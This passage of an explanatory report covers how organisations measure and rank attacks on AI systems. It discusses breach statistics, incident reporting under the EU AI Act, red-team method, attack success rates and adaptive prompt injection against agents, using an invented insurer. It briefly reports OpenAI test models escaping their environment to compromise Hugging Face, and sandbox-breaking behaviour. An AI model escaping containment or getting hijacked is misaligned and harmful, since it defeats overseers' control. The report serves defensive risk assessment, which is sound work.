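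The best-known AI incident of 2026 doesn't fit either group. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider had manipulated OpenAI's models, so the incident doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI systems, but it is relevant to who, or what, might attack.

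### What IBM's breach studies add

IBM has published a yearly study of the cost of data breaches with the research firm Ponemon Institute for two decades. The studies are based on actual breaches, so they are more concrete than surveys about worry. They began to cover attacks on AI in 2025, in an edition that studied 600 organisations (IBM, 2025). The next edition, summarised in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), covered 602 organisations from 17 industries in 16 countries (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

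| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Organisations with an AI model or application attacked | 13% | Roughly one in five |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Average cost of any breach in the study | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

Every organisation in these samples had already suffered a data breach, so the 13% is a share of breached organisations. Quoting it as the chance that a company's AI will be attacked exaggerates the risk, perhaps by a lot. For example, if one company in ten had a breach in a given year, one in five of those would be 2% of all companies. The samples also leave out companies whose AI was attacked without a data breach, so the studies can't establish the true rate.

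The rise between the two reports is probably too big to be due to chance, but it may not mean that attacks became more common. More companies had AI to attack in the second year. In the 2025 report, a further 8% of organisations did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. If all of them had been compromised, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, with almost no rise the following year.

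Whether the 92% figure is evidence that access controls work depends on how common the controls are in general. In the 2026 study, 40% of organisations said they used access controls on their AI models and data. Combining the two figures suggests that roughly 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had their AI attacked (4%), compared with roughly 111 of the 361 without them (31%).

Some of this large difference is probably real. But the calculation assumes that "access controls" had the same meaning in both questions, which may not be true. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because an organisation whose model has just been attacked is likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper", while one with identical controls that had not been attacked would say they were fine.

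In 2026 the most expensive attacks on AI were model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. About 120 organisations reported an attack on their AI, split among several types of attack, so each average may be based on a few dozen cases or fewer. With the two averages only 3% apart, a single very large loss could change their order.

The $5.89 million average is not a suitable estimate of the cost of a successful prompt injection, because it covers only incidents at organisations that had a data breach, and most injections presumably lead to nothing worse than a silly reply from a chatbot. The difference between that figure and the study's overall average, about $0.9 million, might be a better guide to what an attack on AI adds to the cost of a breach. But even that difference could arise because companies with valuable AI systems tend to be large,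 and large companies lose more in any breach.

The high figure for inversion is also surprising, because inversion is laborious and rarely appears in public records. Some respondents may have used the label for any leak through an AI system, including a chatbot that looked up a customer's file and displayed it.

IBM found that many of the attacks came through ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding systems, such as compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. The rates were similar for open-source models and models from outside vendors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM's researchers blamed "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication". The one-in-five figure therefore includes both ordinary break-ins that reached an AI system and attacks that exploited how a model works, in unknown proportions.

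IBM sells security software and services, and advertises its data-protection products beneath its summary of the results. It also reports that using AI and automation in security saves $1.93 million per breach, and it has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells both. Another headline figure, a 56% rise in "AI-driven attacks", counts attacks in which criminals used AI as a tool, so it doesn't show how often AI systems are attacked.

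### Do real attackers prefer cheap methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues give a general reason to expect attacks on models to be rare. Much of the research on evasion uses gradients, which an attacker who knows a model's internals can use to find the small change to an input that will affect the answer most. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for incidents involving gradients or adversarial inputs and found none. They argue that attackers, like businesses, choose the cheapest method that works, and that guessing usually costs less than computing gradients.

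A 2021 contest illustrates how academics can misjudge the effort an attack takes. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Yet the research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed mostly measured an attacker's effort in queries. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted the attacker's working time.

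Real systems also make mathematical attacks harder. Facebook's spam detection passes content through several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the result doesn't appear instantly. An attacker has to get past every layer and can't easily tell which one stopped a message.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) supports the argument with 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some new. Many happened because an organisation had neglected standard security or privacy practices. IBM's findings on connected software and cloud settings are consistent with this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions cases that the literature presents as real, most of them from MITRE's collection. In some, academics attacked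 a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal.

There is less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because two later papers repeat earlier findings without a new search for incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection systems, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, a claim it takes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. Pustozerova and colleagues also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, along with the 32 incidents, for the claim that attackers prefer cheaper methods.

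The AI Incident Database is also a poor source of evidence on whether attackers compute gradients. A journalist who reports that a fraudster fooled a scanner can't tell whether the fraudster computed gradients or got lucky. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Cases from 2025 and 2026 support the principle that attackers choose the easiest method, but they change what assessors should conclude from it. In both the malicious email add-on case and the test of Lilli, the route in was software around the model. Prompt injection fits the principle too, but it works through the model itself. EchoLeak required one well-worded email, which takes about as much effort to send as a phishing message and doesn't need a careless employee to click on it. Assessors who accept the principle should therefore expect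 attackers to use prompt injection wherever a system has something worth taking.

AI is also reducing the labour that skilled work takes. CodeWall's agent did in two hours, without human help, what might have taken a specialist much longer. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) mentions that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported what was then the largest cyberattack conducted using AI agents. An agent that can run a thousand queries overnight removes much of the labour that made evasion and model stealing difficult. The 2022 judgement about which attacks are too much trouble may therefore be out of date.

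Few public cases still show a prompt injection causing a serious loss, which is the sceptics' best remaining argument. But agents with access to money and confidential files are new, so few recorded losses would be expected even if attackers were keen. For now, attackers' preference for easy methods is a good reason to rank gradient-based evasion of a private classifier low, but not to rank prompt injection low for an agent that reads email from strangers.

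### Why attacks go unreported

Agarwal and Nene found that reporting to the main public databases is voluntary and brings no reward, and they suggest that privacy fears discourage organisations from reporting. A company that reports an attack also admits a weakness, possibly to its customers, its insurer and other attackers. Even when organisations disclose an incident, they tend to leave out facts about the company and the application. Grosse and colleagues found that this prevented a thorough investigation of the attackers' motives.

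Some types of attack are also harder to report than others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that data leaks fit established procedures for handling incidents, but model theft, adversarial inputs and attacks on a model's integrity largely do not. Organisations lack clear ways to detect these attacks, trace them or repair the damage. A security team that suspects a poisoned model may not know whom to call or what evidence to preserve. Public records will therefore overrepresent leaks, and possibly also publicly embarrassing failures.

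Outsiders who find a flaw can have trouble reporting it too. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was in scope only 27% of the time. A researcher whose report is out of scope may publish it anyway or drop it, and either way the flaw is unlikely to get a CVE number. Before signing a contract, companies that buy AI could ask whether the supplier has a reporting channel, since a supplier without one will hear about fewer flaws.

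### What a useful report would contain

Bieringer and colleagues designed a standard form for AI security incidents, starting from calls with twelve experts in mid-2024. The form separates the vulnerability from the incident, because one flaw can cause several incidents and one incident can depend on several flaws. It covers the model's type, version, intended use and suppliers, as well as the attack and its consequences. People can report anonymously and leave questions blank. In tests, different people classified the same incidents in similar ways, but a language model was of limited use for classifying them. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted the form as the basis of a reporting standard.

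The form's definition of an incident requires both a breach of security and actual harm. A model theft that its owner discovers early might not qualify, and EchoLeak would count as a vulnerability but not an incident. This definition keeps researchers' demonstrations out of the count of attacks, whereas most public databases include them. It also excludes near misses, from which the aviation industry has learned a great deal.

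Agents need a longer form, because an attack on one can unfold over many steps. In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a list of what investigators would need:

- the complete messages and reasoning, with the source of any outside data and every change to the agent's memory
- how much independence the designers allowed the agent, and how much it had at the time
- the tools it could use and the ones it did use, including the details of each request and response
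- whose identity and permissions it was using, and who or what gave it the task
- which other agents took part and what they sent to each other

The list separates permitted from actual behaviour because the difference helps identify the cause of an incident. If an agent misused a tool it was never supposed to have, the fault lies in its permissions. But if it needed the tool for its job, the cause may be an injected instruction, and removing the tool would break the product.

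The proposal leaves difficult questions open. Complete logs are expensive to store and full of personal data, which EU privacy law requires companies to minimise. An attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no trace in it, and a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Someone could also attack a company to force it to file a report that reveals its secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest publishing broad categories instead of written accounts, which protects victims but removes the detail that makes a case useful to other companies. They also point to European aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people who report, though no comparable scheme exists for attacks on AI.

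Without waiting for a standard, a company can decide which of these items it would want after an attack and check that its systems record them, since it can't recover a missing log afterwards.

### The duty to report in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment or as safety components of certain products. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law.

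Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that amendments in force since 27 July left the Act's general starting date unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Few providers are therefore likely to have anything to report under Article 73 yet.

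Systems already on the market when those rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A fraud or recruitment model that a company bought in 2025 and never redesigned could remain exempt permanently.

The reporting duty is also of limited use for learning about attacks because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it depends on harm and not on compromise. The harms that count are death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A competitor who copies a model might cause none of these, and the four agent flaws with CVE numbers are not known to have caused any.

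A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report incidents to the EU's AI Office instead. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

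The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission still described it as under preparation. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for assuming that each incident involves one system and one event. They give the example of an attacker who causes a series of outages by feeding false data to networked AI systems that control a power grid. Each operator might see only a small part of the incident and not recognise it as an attack.

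Even a complete set of reports might not help outside assessors much, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents but doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

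## Testing the attacks and ranking the risks

To rank its risks, an organisation needs to know how often people will try each attack, how often an attempt will succeed and how much harm a success would do. Incident records and surveys provide little evidence of how often people will try an attack, and the harm depends mostly on the organisation's own business. The chance of success is the easiest to measure, because the organisation can attack its own system many times and count how many attempts succeed.

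### Red teaming a whole system

Sinha and colleagues want red teams that test AI to borrow the procedures that conventional security teams have developed over decades. The testers first choose which attackers to imitate and limit themselves to what those attackers could do. For the invented insurer, they might play a dishonest claimant with one email address and a gang with fifty claimant accounts. They would not start with a copy of System A's internals, because no claimant has one.

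The testers and the company then agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may and may not test, their legal protection, and who reports flaws to whom. For System B, the insurer might have testers work on a copy with made-up claim records and send payments only to an account it owns. It should also get its supplier's consent, because the usage policies of the leading AI providers often don't protect people who test security in good faith.

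Testers should look for easy weaknesses in the software around System B, such as a guessable password, before spending a week writing emails to attack it. They also need to repeat each attack on a language model, because it can respond differently to the same input. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) argue in *AVISE* that a single run therefore tells an assessor very little.

Reporting is harder than in conventional security because many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a flaw as a class and each working attack as one instance of it. If the insurer blocks the email that fooled System B, it closes only one instance, and a reworded email may still work. The testers' report should therefore recommend controls around the model, such as a lower payment limit, and the insurer should test again after introducing them.

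A single success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. To rank the attack against others, the company also needs a rate.

### Reading an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim, but many published figures with this name measure something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model reports two versions. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Anthropic's models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With safeguards on, 0.39% of the attempts against the Opus 5 model succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios (28%). A supplier could correctly quote either figure.

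In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a published comparison of two ways to get a model to break its safety rules used a different count for each. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. The first got 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the best one broke the rules, while the second got only one answer. A method that works once in a hundred tries would score about 98% on the first count and 1% on the second.

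The meaning of a success rate also depends on what the testers counted as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in another study were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate on the harmless requests does not measure safety. The simplest check is to read some of the recorded successes and ask whether they would have bothered anyone.

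Testers often use a second language model to judge whether each attack worked, and this judge makes mistakes. When attacks rarely succeed, false successes can outnumber real ones. Lempinen and colleagues built a judge that was right 92% of the time. If such a judge were wrong about 8% of successes and 8% of failures, a true success rate of 1% would appear as 8.8%. Errors can also distort comparisons. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. For an agent, testers can often avoid the problem by checking what happened, such as whether the insurer's System B sent a payment.

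An average success rate can also hide the attacks that matter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. A low rate for data theft can still be a bigger risk than a high rate for harmless emails. For System B, the insurer should record separate success rates for attacks that obtain a payment, expose someone's claim records or produce a silly reply.

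A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a company will face, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, using the usual rule of thumb of three divided by the number of tests. Real attackers don't pick at random from a set of old attacks, so the true rate could be higher still.

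### Why fixed tests understate a persistent attacker

The easiest way to test a system is to replay known attacks, and some popular scanning tools rely heavily on collections of them. But a real attacker can change an attack that fails, for example by rewriting a malicious email, so a system that passes these tests may still be vulnerable.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against seven models that browse the web. The researchers first used fixed injections on 1,024 tasks, and between 0.5% and 4% succeeded, depending on the model. They then allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the attack after each failure. These adaptive attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant model and 95% against the least resistant.

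CAISI had a similar result with an Anthropic model from late 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. They developed it on one set of tasks and measured it on another, so its success wasn't just due to quirks of the first set. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank and a travel service.

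Anthropic's system card reports another large increase in attack success. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker and ran it against the same model, Opus 5, in the same 40 coding scenarios. Without the safeguards against prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%. With them, it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test and doesn't expect such rates in practice. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios it was then tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system works and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to the 90.93%, but a weaker one to the CAISI result. How far it applies also depends on the system. Anyone can email System B from a new address, and the replies help an attacker see what worked. An attacker could also rent the same supplier's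 model, build a rough imitation of System B and practise on it without alerting the insurer.

Attackers can develop an attack on one model and use it against another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded against all 13 models at least once, though against some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but attacks that worked on the weaker models were not especially likely to work on the more resistant ones. The choice of supplier therefore affects the risk of hijacking, but no supplier in the contest eliminated it.

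Defences that an attacker eventually gets past can still be worth having, because they slow the attacker down. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to hijack an email assistant. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the weakest of three defences and 506 to get past the strongest, though the number varied enormously between teams. Someone typing emails by hand might give up long before the 506th attempt, but an automated attacker would keep going unless the system noticed and blocked it.

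Tests should also include attacks spread over several messages. Cisco's researchers reached success rates of up to 92% against eight openly available models by steering them over a long conversation, and a Cisco manager told Help Net Security that companies should measure resistance to these attacks separately. System B keeps notes on each case, so the insurer's testers should try a series of innocent-looking emails as well as single hostile ones.

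Fixed tests are a quick way to check that an update hasn't reopened an old vulnerability, but the attack success rates used to rank risks should come from testers who could adapt their attacks.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding each time. It fails with chance 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. So:

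chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, this gives 63% after *k* = 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore mean near-certain success for an attacker who can keep trying.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results, which is often untrue of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives them for 1 and 200 attempts on a later model, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. The table compares the observed rates with what the formula predicts from a single attempt.

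| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% |
| Five malicious tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Sonnet 5 browsing the web (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
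| GPT-5.5 browsing the web (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |

The formula's predictions are too high in the first five rows mainly because some targets are much harder to break than others. If an attacker can break one of ten scenarios 10% of the time and the other nine never, the average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% after 100 attempts. The actual rate would be about 10%, because the attacker would almost certainly break the one weak scenario and never break the others. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they ran the same requests many times. Changing a model's settings barely affected the average attack success rate on one attempt but greatly affected the rate over 49 attempts, because the settings changed how the risk was spread across requests.

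The formula's estimate in the last row is too low because the researchers revised their attacks after each failure, which gave later attempts a better chance than the first. They did the same with Sonnet 5, but the differences between tasks apparently mattered more in that case.

If a company blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, *k* stays small unless the attacker keeps finding new addresses. A classifier such as System A normally gives the same answer to the same input until it is next retrained. With a system like that, repeating an identical attempt doesn't improve the claimant's chances, so the claimant has to change something each time.

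The formula is therefore best for showing why a 1% rate should worry anyone whose system accepts unlimited attempts. To estimate the actual chance over many attempts, it is safer to run that many.

### Expected annual loss for the insurer

The expected annual loss is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that one succeeds, times the loss from a success. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, provided the chance is a fair average over the attempts people really make. The figures below are invented.

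| Risk | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored claims against System A | 3,000 | 5% | £1,500 | £225,000 |
| Prompt injection against System B | 200 | 1% | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Poisoning of System A | 0.05 | 30% | £2 million | £30,000 |
| Stealing of System A | 0.1 | 50% | £400,000 | £20,000 |

The first row has the best evidence, because the insurer can study the thousands of claims it handles. But its records show only the doctored claims it caught. To find the 5% that got through, investigators would have to audit a random sample of the claims System A passed for quick payment.

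For prompt injection, the insurer could search old emails for hidden text to estimate the number of attempts, and use its red team's results to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. The £50,000 cost is far above System B's £500 payment limit because most of it comes from dealing with leaked claim records. IBM's average cost for prompt injection would be a poor substitute for this figure, since it covers only organisations that had a data breach.

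The last two rows are largely guesses. The insurer expects one attempt to poison System A every 20 years and one attempt to steal it every ten. It also has to define an attempt consistently. For theft, it counts only serious attempts by someone who has already found a way to see the scores, perhaps through a broker's login. These are rare, but about half might work. Ordinary claimants barely have the access that stealing requires, so applying the 50% to every curious customer would make the result far too high.

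Each estimate needs a range. The simplest method is to vary the least certain number in each row and leave the others alone. With invented ranges, the insurer would get:

| Risk | Least certain number | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored claims | Chance of success, 2% to 10% | £90,000 to £450,000 |
| Prompt injection | Chance of success, 0.1% to 10% | £10,000 to £1 million |
| Poisoning | Attempts per year, 0.01 to 0.2 | £6,000 to £120,000 |
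| Stealing | Attempts per year, 0.02 to 0.3 | £4,000 to £60,000 |

Prompt injection ranks first once its success rate passes 2.25%. At 10%, it costs an expected £1 million a year, well ahead of doctored claims. The gap between 1% and 10% is small by the standards of the published tests, where a better attacker raised the success rate sevenfold in one case and 34-fold in another.

The insurer's own test may not settle the order either. Suppose the red team sends System B 500 hostile emails and five succeed. The measured rate is 1%, but by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, and the top of that range is just high enough to swap the two risks. The range also does not account for attackers who are better than the red team. The insurer therefore does not know which of the two ranks first. More testing of System B would be more useful than a better estimate of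 model stealing, which ranks low either way.

Ranking by the largest single loss gives a different order. Poisoning comes first at £2 million, followed by stealing at £400,000, prompt injection at £50,000 and doctored claims at £1,500. The insurer expects a successful poisoning only about once in 67 years, so the average cost is small, but it would have to pay the £2 million all at once. An organisation that could survive any of these losses can reasonably rank by the average, while a smaller one might care more about the loss that would put it out of business. An assessment can report both columns with no extra work.

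The four figures add up to £375,000, but that total is misleading because the risks are connected. A prompt injection that gets System B to pay a false claim also gives System A a bad example to learn from, and neither row includes that cost. The total also covers only the four risks the insurer chose to score.

### Grids, severity scores and composite scores

Many organisations rank risks with a likelihood-impact grid instead of estimating losses in money. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. This takes only a meeting and some judgement, so it is a reasonable way to cut a long list to the few risks that deserve proper estimates.

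It is much worse at ranking those few. Suppose the insurer scores likelihood as 1 for less than one successful attack in 50 years, 2 for up to one in five years, 3 for up to one a year, 4 for up to ten a year and 5 for more. It scores losses as 1 for less than £1,000, 2 for up to £10,000, 3 for up to £100,000, 4 for up to £1 million and 5 for more. The four risks then score as follows.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Grid score | Expected annual loss |
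|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3 | 12 | £100,000 |
| Doctored claims | 5 | 2 | 10 | £225,000 |
| Stealing | 2 | 4 | 8 | £20,000 |
| Poisoning | 1 | 5 | 5 | £30,000 |

With the same invented estimates, the grid ranks prompt injection above doctored claims and stealing above poisoning, and both rankings are wrong. The top likelihood score covers anything above ten successes a year, so the 150 successful doctored claims score no higher than eleven would. Each extra point usually represents a fivefold or tenfold increase in the real quantity, but the grid treats every step as equal. Different boundaries would give a different order, and few people who look at a coloured grid ask how the boundaries were chosen.

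The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether someone can attack over a network, how difficult the attack is and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Security teams use the score to decide which flaws to fix first. Scoring requires a specific flaw and someone who understands it. The published score normally describes how severe the flaw is in general, so it doesn't include how many attempts a company should expect or how much money it would lose. The same prompt injection flaw could be trivial in a chatbot that recommends films and serious in System B.

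CVSS also fits attacks on AI awkwardly. A doctored claim may fool a classifier that has no flaw a programmer could point to, since every classifier makes some errors. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) add in *CORTEX* that CVSS doesn't follow a system through its life, while an AI system's weaknesses can change as its data and behaviour drift. Their own scheme includes an adapted version of CVSS that keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability and adds bias, drift and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. This broadens the score, but a company worried about attackers may not want a risk to rank higher because the model is hard to explain.

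CORTEX is a composite scheme, which combines several scores into one number. For each of 29 kinds of AI failure it multiplies likelihood (*L*) by impact (*I*) and puts the product through a curve:

*U* = 1 − e^(−*k* × *L* × *I*)

Here *k* sets how steep the curve is. The final score is 0.35 × *U* plus five other scores with a combined weight of 0.65: the sensitivity of the setting, the expected level of regulation, technical exposure, public reach, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Organisations can change the weights. The scheme is useful because it makes people write down facts about the setting that a simple grid ignores.

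The published scores show the problems with adding everything together. Muhammad and colleagues applied the scheme to a general-purpose chatbot and used the same five setting scores for all 29 failures, which adds 0.438 to every result. Two failures with a likelihood of zero therefore score 0.438, while the worst scores 0.770. Within a single system, the setting scores don't affect the ranking, which depends only on likelihood times impact. They can help when comparing systems, for example to decide whether to assess a hospital's diagnostic tool before an internal research model.

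Six failures, including prompt injection and poisoning, tie at 0.756, so the scheme can't be used to choose between them. This is partly because the scoring curve flattens as risk rises. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 10 adds 0.244 to the final score, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.074. The curve therefore bunches the worst risks together, contrary to Muhammad and colleagues' claim that it makes high-risk combinations count for more.

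The likelihoods are based on counts of cases in the AI Incident Database, not rates. Prompt injection, with 42 cases, gets the maximum of 5, and adversarial inputs, with 17, get 2. An insurer that used these defaults would rank poisoning equal to prompt injection and well above doctored claims, which it estimates cost more than the other three risks together. It could enter its own likelihoods instead, but estimating those is most of the work of estimating expected losses, and the result would be a number with no units.

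CORTEX also runs a simulation that recalculates each score 10,000 times, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way, to show how uncertain the score is. The insurer doesn't know the chance of a successful prompt injection to within a factor of ten, so a 10% variation would make its score look far more certain than it is, however many times the simulation ran.

### How a ranking goes wrong

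False precision is the easiest fault to spot. Its signs are scores with two or three decimal places, estimates without ranges, and a firm order between risks whose ranges overlap. A good test is to change the least certain number within its plausible range and see whether the order changes. If it does, the risks should be recorded as tied, with a note on what information would separate them.

Outdated test results are hard to notice because the numbers still look exact. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quoted a Gray Swan benchmark on which an attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the figure for the same model on the same benchmark was 4.8%. The tests now used 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, and included cases in which a safety filter passes a request to an older model. An insurer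 still using the July figure in its risk ranking would have been relying on a number less than half the updated one.

The comparison between suppliers was more stable. The best rival model had an attack success rate of 16.5% in July. In September the best rival was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models led both times. Anthropic published these results, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Published benchmarks are therefore more useful for choosing a supplier than for estimating the chance that an attack succeeds. A test is probably out of date if it is older than the model now in use, if its attacks haven't changed since last year, or if it has never produced a worse result than the time before.

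Some rankings go wrong because nobody revises them after the system changes. A supplier can change which model answers requests without the customer doing anything. Fable 5.1, for example, sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company using the overall score to judge Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly be judging Opus 4.8.

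About ten weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than 5.1, so the older model presumably answers fewer of them. The September score no longer describes what customers get, and may now be too pessimistic. Testers can miss such changes too. Gray Swan found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking", meaning without reasoning at length before answering, had come from models that were reasoning, because a default setting had changed.

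The company's own changes matter just as much. If the insurer raised System B's payment limit from £500 to £5,000, or let it change customers' bank details, the loss from a successful injection would rise even though the model was the same. The setting can also greatly affect an attack's chance of success. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that the model was vulnerable from the first attempt when it operated a screen.

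The signs of a neglected ranking are an outdated model version, a list of tools that omits some the system can now use, and scores that haven't changed since launch. The system's owner can prevent this by deciding in advance which events trigger a new test. For System B, these should include a new model version, a new tool or data source, a higher payment limit and a successful attack on a similar system elsewhere. The insurer retrains System A every month, so the audit of quickly paid claims should also be monthly.

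## How risk judgements affect decisions to adopt AI

Once an organisation has ranked its risks, its managers must decide whether to deploy each system as designed, deploy it with limits, delay it or reject it.

Limits on an AI system usually restrict what it can reach or require a person to check what it does. A firm might let a chatbot read only its public website, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains very little. Or it might let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve each one. Restricting access prevents the firm from using the system for tasks that need more data or tools, while approval takes staff time for as long as the system runs.

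Delaying adoption makes sense if the firm expects to learn something useful, such as the result of a red-team test, or expects the supplier to fix a weakness, but the firm goes without the benefits in the meantime. A firm that refuses to adopt the tool loses the benefits altogether and may not remove the risk, because employees who want the tool can still use it without approval, which is known as shadow AI.

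British organisations described such choices in interviews for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). One small firm was adopting AI slowly, and its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot that was "like talking to our website". A large travel business wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI. A charity let its staff use only a "closed-source" tool because it believed this kept data in-house. That reasoning is doubtful, because most closed models run on the supplier's computers, while an organisation can run an open-source model on its own. The charity may have meant that it had banned public chatbots.

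Knowing about a security weakness doesn't always stop a firm from buying a product. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business bought a customer database that didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even though the interviewee had pointed this out when the work began. The product was ordinary software, but a firm could easily make the same choice about an AI tool.

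Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI and what has hindered adoption. They therefore do not distinguish a firm that deploys a system with strict limits from one that deploys it with none. If fear of attack mostly leads firms to add limits, these surveys will miss most of its effect.

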